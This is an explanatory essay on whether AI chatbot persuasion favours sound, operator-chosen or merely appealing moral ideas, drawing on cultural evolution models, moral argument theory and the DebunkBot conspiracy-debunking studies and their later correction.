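# Whether AI persuasion spreads correct moral ideas or merely persuasive ones

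## What a transmission bias is and three things AI persuasion might favour

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, mostly chatbots, to change what people believe, value or do. It can be deliberate, as when a campaign builds a chatbot to win votes, or a side effect of an ordinary conversation in which someone asks for advice. It might change people's moral views, such as what they owe to strangers, whether a lie can be kind, or how much an animal's pain counts. People have always picked up most of these views from other people, but now they also discuss them with chatbots, and one chatbot can hold a very large number of conversations at once. A small bias in those conversations could, over years, change which moral ideas are common. The bias might favour ideas that are correct, ideas that somebody has chosen, or ideas that happen to be easy to argue for.

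### How ideas spread

Cultural evolution is the field that studies changes of this sort. It starts from the fact that people hold different ideas and pass them on, and that some ideas spread to more people than others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines culture as any information that people learn socially, including beliefs, skills and norms. Human genes come only from parents, but ideas also come from teachers, friends, books and the internet. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Boyd and Richerson (1985) supplied much of the field's mathematics, adapted from population biology. Richerson and Boyd (2000) later wrote in *Evolution* that people receive their genes passively but choose among ideas. Each choice has a tiny effect, but many choices together can transform a society.

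The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) describes Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin's objection to the comparison with biology. They hold that culture contains nothing like biological reproduction or natural selection, and that treating it as if it did leaves out relations of power. Most researchers in the field respond by making a more limited comparison. They measure how common an idea is at one time and try to explain how common it is later, which is enough for the question about AI. The objection about power still partly applies, though, because whoever decides what a chatbot argues has a power that counting opinions does not reveal.

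A transmission bias is any regular tendency for people to pass on or adopt some ideas more often than competing ones. "Bias" is meant statistically here and doesn't imply a fault. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* treats such a bias as present when an idea's rate of transmission exceeds its share of the population. Suppose one person in ten thinks it wrong to eat meat. If newcomers took their opinions at random from the people around them, about one newcomer in ten would think so too. If two in ten do, something other than chance is favouring that view.

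Boyd and Richerson distinguished three kinds of transmission bias, and later reviews have kept the distinctions but changed most of the names. A content bias comes from features of the idea itself. People retell the story of one dog left in a hot car and forget the figures on how many hens die in transport, so concern for dogs spreads further than concern for hens. The feature that helps an idea spread may or may not be a merit. Henrich and McElreath (2003), in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, give the example of steel axes, which people prefer to stone ones because they make it much less work to cut down a tree. But they stress that human minds also favour some ideas by accident, and that a preference which served people well in ancient conditions may now promote harmful practices.

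Prestige bias, or more generally source bias, makes people more or less likely to adopt an idea depending on who holds it. For example, a pupil hears that a teacher she admires won't buy clothes from sweatshops, and comes to think such purchases are wrong before she has heard any reasons. Learners often can't tell which of a person's habits made them successful, so they tend to copy all of them. *Model 4*, a tutorial simulation, shows how a trait with no merit of its own can then spread by "hitch-hiking" on a useful one. A footballer's haircut can spread this way, and a chatbot's moral opinions might too, if people who find the chatbot good at fixing spreadsheets begin to treat it as a good source in general.

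Conformity bias is the tendency to copy the majority disproportionately. A new employee who thinks it dishonest to pad an expenses claim sees that seven in ten of her colleagues do it. If she copied one colleague at random, she would have a 70 per cent chance of joining in, but if she had a conformity bias, her chance would be higher. Copying the majority can be a sensible way to learn. Henrich and McElreath imagine hunters who each have a 60 per cent chance of noticing which of two weapons is better. A hunter who copies the majority of ten others raises his chance of choosing the better weapon to 75 per cent.

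Reviewers disagree about how to classify conformity. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, treat it as a bias about how common a trait is, while Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, group it with prestige, as a bias about who people copy rather than what they copy. The distinction between content and source is clearer, and experiments can vary the two separately. Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, varied the prestige of a storyteller's accent independently of the kinds of content in the story, including moral content. These distinctions matter for AI because a chatbot can give good reasons, sound like an expert, or mention that most people now agree.

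### What a chatbot is and who steers it

The program behind a modern chatbot is a large language model. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) describes these models, including GPT and Claude, as systems that developers train on internet-scale text to produce human-sounding language. In the main stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Because the training text contains arguments from every side of most disputes, the same model can argue for vegetarianism in one conversation and against it in the next.

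The case an AI model makes can depend on its system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. The prompt may give the model a name and a tone, list subjects to avoid, or tell it which side of a question to argue. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to argue for a conspiracy theory with some people and against one with others. In another version, they added a line to the system prompt telling the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A short instruction like this affects every conversation that uses the prompt.

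An operator is whoever sets an AI's instructions or aims. That may be the developer, who shapes the model in training, or a business, campaign or government that deploys the model with its own system prompt. Theories of cultural evolution mostly focus on how learners choose what or whom to copy, whereas an operator decides what the learner gets to hear. The effect is still a transmission bias in the broad sense, because the operator's preferred idea gains more new holders than it otherwise would. A chatbot's answers can also tilt towards some ideas without anyone intending it. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* also points out that training text tends to overrepresent certain parts of the world, which can affect what a model writes.

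### One moral idea, three possible fates

Take the idea that the suffering of farm animals matters, enough that people should accept some cost to reduce it. Suppose, for the sake of the example, that it is sound. (What "sound" means for a moral idea is a matter of dispute, and a reader who thinks this one mistaken can swap the labels without harming the argument.)

AI persuasion might help sound ideas spread faster. A chatbot can lay out what is known about pain in hens, ask why a difference of species should count when a difference of skin colour does not, and answer objections. A chatbot told to argue the opposite has fewer good arguments to use. If listeners can tell a strong argument from a weak one, the idea that animals matter morally will spread even when both sides use equally good chatbots equally often.

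Or AI persuasion might speed up the spread of whatever ideas its operators favour. For example, an animal charity might run a chatbot that argues for the welfare of hens, while a meat producer runs a recipe assistant told to reassure customers who have doubts. If each moves its users by about the same amount, whether concern for animals spreads depends on which one talks to more people, regardless of whether the argument for it is sound.

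The remaining possibility is that AI persuasion speeds the spread of whichever moral ideas are most persuasive. Pigs, unlike farmed shrimp, have expressive faces, and a chatbot can tell a moving story about a particular pig. The case for shrimp rests on large numbers and on uncertainty about what a shrimp feels. Concern for pigs would therefore spread while concern for shrimp stalled, whatever the merits of each, even if no operator intended it.

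This last answer can look trivially true, and it differs from the first only if an idea can be persuasive without being sound. If listeners respond only to good reasons, the two answers are equivalent.

The writer Scott Alexander has terms for the difference, collected in *Asymmetric Weapons*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning. A symmetric weapon works equally well for either side, and Alexander counts rhetoric and violence as examples. An asymmetric weapon works better for the side that is right, and his example is logical debate, at least among people who are charitable, intelligent and wise. Davis Kingsley warns in the entry that a weapon can also be asymmetric in favour of the wrong side. It matters which kind of weapon a persuasive chatbot is, because if it is symmetric, the views of the operators with the most users will prevail.

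The answers can all be partly right at once. Suppose a model argues for one side of a moral question, and write the distance it moves its listeners towards that side as

shift = a + bS + cF

Here S is 1 if the side is sound and 0 if it isn't, and F is 1 if the side has an appealing feature unrelated to its soundness, such as an expressive face. The number a is the effect an operator gets by choosing a side, whichever side it is, b is the bonus for being right, and c is the bonus for appeal. With invented values of a = 5, b = 2 and c = 3 points on a 100-point scale, a chatbot arguing for shrimp (sound, but without the appealing feature) moves people 7 points. A chatbot arguing that cheap food comes first (unsound in this example, but appealing) moves them 8, so the unsound side does slightly better even though being right helps. Reaching three times as many people would make more difference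 than either bonus.

An experiment can pull these numbers apart if the same model argues both sides of many questions with equal effort:

- If soundness helps, the sound side shows larger shifts than the unsound side, even between cases of equal appeal.
- If only the operator's choice matters, people move towards whichever side the model takes, and by similar distances.
- If appeal is what counts, the gaps between sides follow the appealing features, and soundness predicts nothing further once those features are equal.

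Soundness might even be a disadvantage in persuasion. Costello and colleagues consider three possibilities for factual claims: true claims might persuade better because more and stronger evidence supports them; true and false claims might persuade equally well; or false claims might persuade better because a speaker who isn't constrained by the truth can pick the most compelling argument available.

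### Speed and direction

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists, among the field's new questions, whether AI is accelerating human cultural evolution. An answer would settle less than it seems to, because a faster change may be a change in either direction. *Model 3*, a companion tutorial to the one on hitch-hiking, helps to make this exact. Everyone holds idea A or idea B. In each round every person meets someone at random, and a holder of B who meets a holder of A switches with probability s. If p is the share of people who hold A, the share in the next round is

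p′ = p + p(1 − p)s

A spreads slowly while few people hold it, fastest when the population is evenly split, and slowly again when few holders of B are left to convert. With a larger s, the population reaches the same end state sooner.

Persuasion in real life runs both ways, so let holders of A also switch when they meet holders of B. With a separate probability for each direction, the rule becomes

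p′ = p + p(1 − p)(s_A − s_B)

and only the difference between the two probabilities affects the trend. Let A be the idea that animal suffering matters, and start with one person in a hundred holding it. If s_A is 0.06 and s_B is 0.04, A reaches half the population after about 230 rounds. An AI that doubles both probabilities gets it there in about 117. An AI that adds 0.05 to s_B alone reverses the sign, and A dwindles away. The odd case is an AI that adds 0.05 to both. Many more people change their minds in every round, and the trend stays exactly where it was.

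If operators on opposite sides are equally active, their efforts roughly cancel, and even a small advantage for sounder ideas, or for more appealing ones, can decide the outcome. An AI that only speeds up moral argument brings people sooner to wherever that argument was already heading, whether right or wrong. Anyone who expects AI to hasten moral progress is therefore also claiming that human moral argument already heads the right way without it.

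### Why facts are only a partial guide to morals

Much of the research on AI persuasion concerns factual beliefs, because researchers can check facts. Costello and colleagues chose conspiracy theories as a stand-in for claims that deserve little credence, while granting that some conspiracy theories are true. Researchers can't check moral claims in the same way. To show that the sound side of a moral debate persuaded better, they first have to decide which side was sound, and people who disagree about the morality of eating meat will disagree about that too.

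The mechanism may also differ. True claims are usually expected to persuade better because there is more evidence for them than for false ones, which gives an honest advocate more material. Moral arguments use evidence too, but they also rely on principles, comparisons between cases and appeals to consistency. Alexander thinks the better side has the advantage there as well, and expects it to invoke more compelling moral principles under ideal conditions. He may be right, but we can't tell by testing whether true claims about vaccines persuade better than false ones.

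Still, moral and factual beliefs are connected. The anthropologist Adam Kuper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that ideas do not come in separate units as genes do. Moral ideas about animals, for example, usually come with beliefs about what animals can feel. Someone who learns from a chatbot that fish probably feel pain may change their mind about fishing without hearing a moral argument. Someone else may accept every fact about fish and still think that their pain doesn't matter. An experiment on factual beliefs is relevant to the first person but has little relevance to the second.

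## Setting a baseline from moral arguments between people

Moral opinions were changing long before people could discuss them with chatbots. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the odds of a person finding homosexuality justifiable have nearly doubled every ten years across the 92 countries with repeated surveys. Acceptance of sex before marriage rose more slowly, and acceptance of adultery fell. To know what AI adds to such trends, we need some account of what was already driving them.

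Moral argument theory, which Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling published in 2015, is the account with the most detailed predictions. It holds that an opinion gains supporters when people can defend it with reasons that nearly everyone accepts. In cultural evolution terms, this is a content bias, because the advantage comes from the arguments for an opinion, regardless of who holds it.

### Four assumptions

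Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, set out what the theory assumes:

1. People regularly hear arguments about moral issues, in conversation or through the media.
2. Arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty matter to nearly everyone. Arguments about loyalty, authority or purity matter mainly to conservatives.
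3. People broadly agree about which kinds of argument can justify which opinion, even when they disagree about the opinion.
4. People are more likely to change their minds when an argument is of a kind that matters to them.

The second assumption comes from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a handful of types. Psychologists call harm, fairness and liberty "individualizing" concerns, because they are about what happens to individuals, and call the others "binding", because they hold groups together. According to *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023), many people hardly value binding arguments at all, and almost nobody values them above individualizing ones. In this theory, a "liberal" responds only to individualizing arguments, and a "conservative" responds to both.

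The third assumption is less optimistic than it may sound, because people can recognise an argument for the other side without being moved by it. Supporters of gay marriage usually appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents to sanctity and authority. An opponent can still see that "banning it treats people unequally" is an argument for gay marriage.

### Why liberals move first

In the theory's computer model, each agent holds one of two opinions on an issue. One opinion has the advantage of being easier to justify with individualizing arguments. In each round, an agent has a small probability d of hearing an argument for another agent's opinion. A liberal who hears an argument for the advantaged opinion switches to it with probability s. A liberal who holds the advantaged opinion and hears an argument for the other one switches with the lower probability (1 − a)s, where a is the size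 of the advantage, between 0 and 1. Conservatives switch in either direction with probability s.

Let q be the share of liberals in the population, l and c the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, and p the share of everyone who holds it. The equations in Strimling and colleagues' paper then simplify to

change in l = ds[al(1 − p) − (1 − q)(l − c)]

change in c = dsq(l − c)

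Averaging over the two groups gives

change in p = dsqa × l(1 − p)

So the trend disappears if there are no liberals (q = 0) or if neither side has an advantage (a = 0). Suppose half the population is liberal, both groups start evenly split, a is 0.4 and d times s is 0.1. In the first round, liberals gain one percentage point and conservatives gain nothing. After thirty rounds, about 70 per cent of liberals and 61 per cent of conservatives hold the advantaged opinion. A pollster who surveyed them only then would see polarisation, even though both groups are moving towards that opinion.

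The equation for conservatives is the same one that would result if they simply adopted the opinion of whomever they last met. Conservatives in the model do respond to arguments, but the arguments on the two sides cancel out, so they drift towards the advantaged opinion only because liberals have made it more common. The better-justified side therefore wins over part of the population by what amounts to copying, even though the theory is about arguments.

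### Measuring an argument advantage

To find out which side has the advantage, researchers ask people. Eriksson and colleagues recruited 215 Americans online and showed them statements such as "By law, prayer should not be allowed in public schools." Participants answered yes or no, ticked the kinds of argument that supported their answer, and then ticked those they would expect from someone who had answered the other way. The score for each participant is

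argument advantage of "yes" = (kinds that fit "yes")/4 − (kinds that fit "no")/4

where only harm, violence, fairness and liberty count. In the published example, a participant thinks that harm and fairness arguments could justify "yes" and that a liberty argument could justify "no". The advantage of "yes" is then 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25. The researchers average these scores over everyone who judged the statement. The scale runs from −1 to 1, but the averages ran only from −0.24 to 0.28. Scores from liberals and scores from conservatives had a correlation of 0.92, which is good support for the third assumption.

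The idea that people should make some sacrifices to reduce the suffering of farm animals might score about the same as the published example. Arguments about harm and violence support it, and arguments about liberty support letting people eat what they like. But the formula counts only the kinds of argument, so a weak argument about harm adds a quarter to the score, just as a decisive one does.

### What the polls show

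The theory's first large test used American polls. In *Trends in public opinion*, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues wanted to explain why opinion had moved dramatically on gay rights but barely on abortion rights. Their 2019 study covered 74 moral issues over 44 years. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports that the balance of individualizing arguments explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed, while binding arguments explained little.

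The raters judged the arguments after most of the change had happened, which may have influenced their ratings. Perhaps people find fairness arguments for gay rights natural because gay rights won public support. A forecast is less open to that objection. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) made one for 2018 to 2020 in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, and Eriksson and colleagues describe the predictions as accurate.

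If discussion drives the change, people who discuss more should be more likely to hold the advantaged opinion. Eriksson and colleagues tested this with two long-running American surveys, the General Social Survey (81 moral issues, 4,395 people) and the American National Election Studies (27 issues, 17,653 people). To estimate the effect of discussion, they kept the 68 issues on which the advantage was large enough to measure reliably. Among liberals, a one-standard-deviation increase in how often a person discussed politics was associated with 13 per cent higher odds of holding the advantaged opinion, and the link was stronger on issues where the advantage was larger. Among conservatives, one survey showed no link and the other showed a slight link in the opposite direction.

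This fits the theory only loosely, because the model allows a small effect in either direction among conservatives, depending on how often they talk to liberals. People also reported only once how much they talked, and nobody assigned them to talk more, so liberals with strong views may talk more because they enjoy discussing them.

The widest test is the 2025 study by Strimling and colleagues, which covered 33 issues in 94 societies. They registered their main prediction in advance and asked 965 people in the United States and Greece to rate how well each kind of argument applied to each side of an issue. The two countries' ratings agreed almost perfectly. They then compared the ratings with changes in opinion in surveys going back to the 1980s. In the registered analyses, the correlation between argument advantage and opinion change was 0.87 for ten issues from one group of surveys and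 0.54 for fifteen issues from another. With all the available data it was 0.63, so argument advantage accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in opinion change between issues. Opinion also moved faster in societies whose people rely more on individualizing arguments.

A few of the issues, using all the available data, show both the pattern and the exceptions:

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Odds of holding it, after ten years |
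|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | × 1.9 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | × 0.8 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | × 1.4 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | × 1.3 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | × 0.8 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | × 1.15 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | × 0.7 |

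Strimling and colleagues suggest that the theory's prediction about immigrants' rights was wrong because rising migration changed the facts people were arguing about, and the theory leaves such changes out. The prediction about beating children was also wrong, but by less.

Changes in everyday manners seem to fit the theory only in part. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms. Compared with data from twenty years earlier, norms had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most inconsiderate and the most vulgar behaviour. Growing concern about harm could explain the stricter norms about inconsiderate behaviour. The stricter norms about vulgarity are harder to explain, because they look like purity norms, which the theory predicts will weaken.

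A study of AI can use these findings to forecast how moral opinions would have changed without AI. If people who talk to a chatbot become more accepting of divorce, they may only be changing their minds as they would have through talking to other people. It would be more informative to find a chatbot that moves people against the argument advantage, or much faster than other people do.

### Changing minds with a few sentences

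Polls can't show that arguments cause the change, so Jansson and Strimling ran an experiment. American participants rated their agreement with nine moral claims on a scale from −100 to 100. The claims leaned in different political directions, and included that pornography should be illegal and that same-sex couples should be able to marry. A week later they rated the claims again, after a random two-thirds of them had read a short argument for each. Some read individualizing arguments, such as that the pornography business exploits women. Others read binding arguments for the same claims, such as that pornography promotes sinful behaviour. Of the 795 people who took the first survey, 466 came back and 375 passed the attention checks.

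Without any arguments, agreement fell by about three points among both liberals and conservatives. Individualizing arguments raised it by five to six points in both groups. Binding arguments raised it by 4.5 points among conservatives. Among liberals who read them, agreement fell by 5.5 points, which did not differ reliably from the drop among liberals who read no arguments. "There is a built-in moral tilt in the debate," Strimling says in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*.

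The match between argument and listener seems to matter in other ways too. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes an experiment in which people read an essay about legalising marijuana. Those who had moral reasons for their original opinion found moral arguments more persuasive than economic ones.

Compared with the control group, the individualizing arguments moved ratings by about nine points on a 200-point scale, but participants gave their ratings straight after reading, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The experiment shows that a skilled writer can find an individualizing argument for a conservative claim, though people don't usually try to. In a pilot study with 88 people, Jansson and Strimling found that conservatives used both kinds of argument equally often, while liberals leaned towards the individualizing kind. If the tilt in public debate depends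 partly on such habits, a chatbot that always picks the argument best suited to its listener could weaken that tilt.

### Does reasoning drive moral progress?

Many philosophers go further than moral argument theory and hold that reasoning has improved people's moral beliefs. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, for example, think that people notice inconsistencies in how they treat similar cases and revise the belief that is harder to defend. If people have accurate information about other groups, these revisions should lead towards equality and inclusion.

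Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examined the evidence for such views and concluded that nobody knows whether they are true. They question the claim that reasoning is a direct cause, meaning that many people reason their way to new beliefs. They distinguish this from reasoning as an indirect cause, where a few people do so and everyone else follows through prestige, law or conformity.

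Rehren and Blunden found that Kumar and Campbell's general evidence consisted of three papers on trolley problems, in which people judge whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The order of the cases changed people's answers, perhaps because they were trying to be consistent. But this effect has competing explanations, and in one paper it was half a point on a seven-point scale. Small effects could add up if people reasoned often and the changes lasted, but Rehren and Blunden knew of no studies that had followed people for long enough to tell.

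The historical evidence has other gaps. To credit reasoning with the decline of racism, for example, one would have to show that the people whose morals changed had first learned new facts, and rule out common causes such as rising prosperity or pressure to conform. Even then, feelings might have caused the change. When contact between groups reduces prejudice, research suggests that it does so mainly by easing anxiety and encouraging empathy, and less by increasing knowledge about the other group.

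In reply to the last point, May and Kumar argue that reasoning can be quick and unconscious, so evidence of a gut reaction doesn't show that no reasoning took place. Others see reason and feeling as working together. The Prindle Institute (2023) gives the example of the Republican politicians Rob Portman and Dick Cheney, who each had a gay loved one. On this view, love and respect removed the barriers, and reasoning about what their loved one deserved could then change their moral attitudes. *Harnessing Moral Psychology to Reduce Meat Consumption* likewise concludes that durable social change requires reasoning embedded in social life. These replies are plausible, but they make the claim harder to test because, on these accounts, almost any change of heart involves some reasoning. They also make chatbots a less obvious substitute for friends, who offer affection as well as arguments.

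Moral argument theory offers a better reply, I think it is fair to say, on one point only: common causes.

Rising prosperity could make people more tolerant in general, but to explain the pattern, it would also have to move dozens of separate opinions roughly in proportion to their argument advantage. Strimling and colleagues know of no rival theory that has made predictions issue by issue.

That doesn't settle the matter. In their data, opinions with more binding arguments behind them lost support (a correlation of −0.65). We would expect this if fairness arguments were persuading people, but also if religion and tradition were losing influence for unrelated reasons. Rehren and Blunden mainly criticise other studies for small effects and unknown persistence, and the experiment with 375 Americans is no stronger on either point.

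### Winning an argument and being right

Even if moral argument theory is entirely correct about why opinions spread, it would predict only which opinions will spread, not which are correct. Two people who disagree about whether the growing acceptance of euthanasia is humane or catastrophic can use the same table of argument advantages to make the same forecast.

Whether the winning opinions tend to be right depends partly on whether arguments from loyalty, authority and purity, which liberals ignore, have real moral weight. If they don't, ignoring them removes irrelevant considerations, and opinion should improve as it follows the remaining arguments. If they do, the process systematically excludes relevant considerations. The theory doesn't establish which is true, and deciding requires a standard of moral correctness.

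By one popular standard, morality improves as people extend their concern beyond their own group. Steven Pinker and Peter Singer have both argued that this circle of concern has been expanding, and that reason has helped to expand it. *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism* (Jetter, 2026) tested the idea on 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000. Jetter counted words about care and fairness, which he treats as universal, and subtracted words about loyalty and authority, which he treats as communal. Universal language declined relative to communal language in all six of the main languages he studied, and also in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. The working-paper version (Jetter, 2024) reports a drop of two to three standard deviations. People can also reason on behalf of their nation, and words that signal reasoning, such as "because" and "effect", became more common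 alongside universal language but even more so alongside communal language.

Counting words is a crude way to measure moral concern. *On the post-Enlightenment evolution of moral universalism (2025)*, a blog post whose author had read only Jetter's abstract, cites a study of about 3,000 nineteenth-century British novels. In those novels, abstract words became less common and concrete words more common. Jetter's method would record a decline if a novelist stopped writing "compassion" and instead described a woman feeding a stranger's child, even though the novelist had not become less compassionate. People may also stop writing about a right once nobody disputes it. Neither point easily explains why communal words became more common in English, French and Spanish.

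Jetter also found that universal language recovered in the second half of the twentieth century in English, French and Italian. The polls behind moral argument theory nearly all come from that period or later, so the two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to, and the recent trend may not be a permanent feature of moral argument. The exception on immigrants' rights is also a reason for caution here. Of the issues in the table, this one is most directly about extending concern to outsiders, and support fell even though the widely accepted arguments favoured it.

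## Checking that an AI conversation changed a belief and that the change lasts

Jansson and Strimling measured the shift in people's views immediately after they read the moral arguments, so it may have disappeared by that evening. Persuasion that fades so fast would do little to spread any idea. The best evidence that a conversation with a chatbot can have a longer effect comes from research on conspiracy theories, which psychologists had long treated as the standard example of beliefs that evidence can't change. These are factual beliefs, but a study of moral persuasion would need the same safeguards as that research.

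In the best-known study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024, *Science*), each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then argued against the theory for three rounds, using instructions that included the participant's reasons and rating. After the conversation, which took about eight minutes, the participant rated the same sentence again. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64.

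### Comparing the change with something

Some of that fall might have happened without any argument. The researchers kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, and a few of them will have rated it unusually high by chance. Such people tend to give lower ratings the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

The study's data seem to contain an example. In the first of two experiments, participants also rated 15 popular conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. In the control group, which heard no arguments against any theory, average belief in these theories rose by 1.6 points. But the control group's belief in theories that participants had initially rated above 50 fell by 3.3 points. The treated group's belief in such theories fell by 9.4 points, so perhaps a third of that fall would have happened anyway.

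A sound study therefore subtracts one change from another:

effect = change after the debunking conversation − change after the control conversation

The subtraction is fair only if the two groups are alike, and random assignment makes them alike on average, including in ways nobody measured. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 60 per cent of participants to the debunking conversation. The others talked to the same model about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats. Both groups typed to an AI, so the novelty of doing so can't explain a difference between them. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more after debunking than after the control conversation. The difference was 12.3 points in the second experiment and 11 in a supplementary experiment with less attentive survey-takers.

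Researchers built a public website where anyone could argue with their "DebunkBot". *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) found that 61 per cent of the visitors who finished became less certain of their theory, while 17 per cent became more certain. The site had no control group, so nobody knows how many would have changed their rating after an unrelated conversation, such as one about dogs. The rating slider also started at 50, so a visitor who first rated a theory at 90 and then clicked past the second slider without moving it would be recorded as losing 40 points of belief.

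The visitors were also an unusual group. About two-thirds were Democrats, and more visitors had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. A third of respondents asked the researchers not to use their data. Dollman particularly regrets losing them, because people that suspicious are the most important ones to include in a study of conspiracy theories.

### Quitting and politeness

Random assignment keeps the groups in a study comparable only while people stay in it. Suppose 100 people start a debunking conversation, and 80 of them would lower their belief by 15 points while the other 20 wouldn't change theirs. The true average effect is 12 points. If those 20 get annoyed and close the window, the researchers will see an effect of 15 points.

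In the first experiment of the *Science* study, only 1.8 per cent of participants dropped out, at similar rates in the two groups. Dropout was more of a problem in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), which tested debunking in the days after two American shootings. In its first experiment, 32 people quit during the debunking conversation, compared with three in the unrelated conversation and none among those who read a list of facts. The researchers counted everyone who quit as not having changed their mind. They also calculated a worst case, in which the people who quit were the ones who would have made the effect look smallest. In that case, debunking still reduced participants' belief in their own theory more than the unrelated conversation did, but possibly no more than the list of facts did.

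Participants may also report a changed belief just to be polite, and this is harder to rule out. After eight minutes of hearing that a theory is false, a participant can guess which answer the researchers want. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and the control group doesn't remove it, because people who chatted about firefighters get no such hint. Costello, Rabb and colleagues cite earlier research, including tests by Mummolo and Peterson, which found that demand effects are not a meaningful problem in anonymous online experiments.

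In the *Science* study, about 1 per cent of participants happened to name a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The model was also told to talk them out of it, but their belief did not reliably fall, a difference of about 20 points from the other participants. People who only wanted to please would presumably have given way here too, which suggests that the other participants' beliefs did change. The evidence is weak, because so few people named a real conspiracy and the model may have argued less forcefully against a true claim.

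### Ten days and two months later

Researchers can't learn whether a change lasts without asking again. Costello and colleagues recontacted the participants in their first experiment after ten days and after two months. Durability is then a fraction:

durability = effect at the follow-up ÷ effect straight after the conversation

In the first experiment, belief two months after the conversation differed by 0.03 points from belief just after it, although the margin of error allows for a fading of about two points. The 14 per cent of participants who didn't complete the follow-up may have been those who returned to their original beliefs. When the researchers assumed that all of them had, an effect of 12.7 points remained. The second experiment had no such follow-up, so the evidence that the change lasts comes from the first.

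The conversations also reduced belief in theories that weren't discussed. In the treated group, belief in the popular conspiracy theories fell by 3.1 points right after the conversation and was still 2.5 points below its starting level two months later. This effect is much smaller than the effect on the discussed theory, but someone who is just being agreeable about the moon landing has little reason to also doubt conspiracy theories about Princess Diana's death. Participants also said they were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, but nobody checked whether they did.

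People changed less if the theory was important to their view of the world. Among those who gave it the highest importance rating, the effect was 5.8 points, with an uncertainty range from almost 0 to 11. Many moral beliefs are important to people in this way, which is one reason not to expect effects of 12 or 17 points on them.

### The correction

In June 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. Journals use these notices to warn readers about a possible problem they are still investigating. *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan's summary for the journal's publisher, describes two faults. The screening rules in the article did not match those in the published analysis code, and an error in the merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset.

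The screening determines whose beliefs go into the average. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 157 people who had not offered a genuine conspiracy theory, 56 who rated their theory below 50, and 55 whose theory the AI had summarised wrongly. They reported 774 participants after these exclusions. If the code applies slightly different rules from those in the article, the average will cover a different set of people.

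According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the authors had reported the problems to the journal themselves the month before. They told *Science* that a corrected analysis matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello said none of the findings or conclusions would change. At that point, the authors' own statements were the only evidence readers had for these claims.

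In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released the corrected data. It covers 2,094 people who passed the screening, 748 in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The main analyses use the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation, about 7 per cent fewer than the 2,190 the article had reported.

The summary accompanying the corrected data repeats the main claims that belief fell by about 20 per cent, that the effect remained after two months, that it held for many kinds of theory and for deeply entrenched believers, and that it extended to unrelated theories and to what people intended to do. Some details changed, including the standard errors, which are used to calculate margins of error. The article said it had used the "robust" kind, which makes fewer assumptions, but the original code used the ordinary kind, as does the correction. The more exact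 figures above, such as 16.8 and 12.3 points, come from the original article and could change slightly. *Science* does not appear to have published its final notice by early December 2026.

New data would be more reassuring than a corrected spreadsheet. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Dollman's analysis isn't another independent replication, because Costello supplied the data and there was no control group. Nyhan's experiments are valuable even though there are only two, because most of the other studies on the subject share authors with the original.

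### What did the persuading

A chatbot might change people's minds because of what it tells them, or because they think computers are clever and impartial. In cultural evolution terms, the first would be a content bias and the second a source bias.

In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) tested eight versions of the debunking conversation on 1,297 people, varying how they interacted with GPT-4. The effect held up in most versions. Costello, Rabb and colleagues later concluded from such variations that relevant facts and evidence were the key ingredient.

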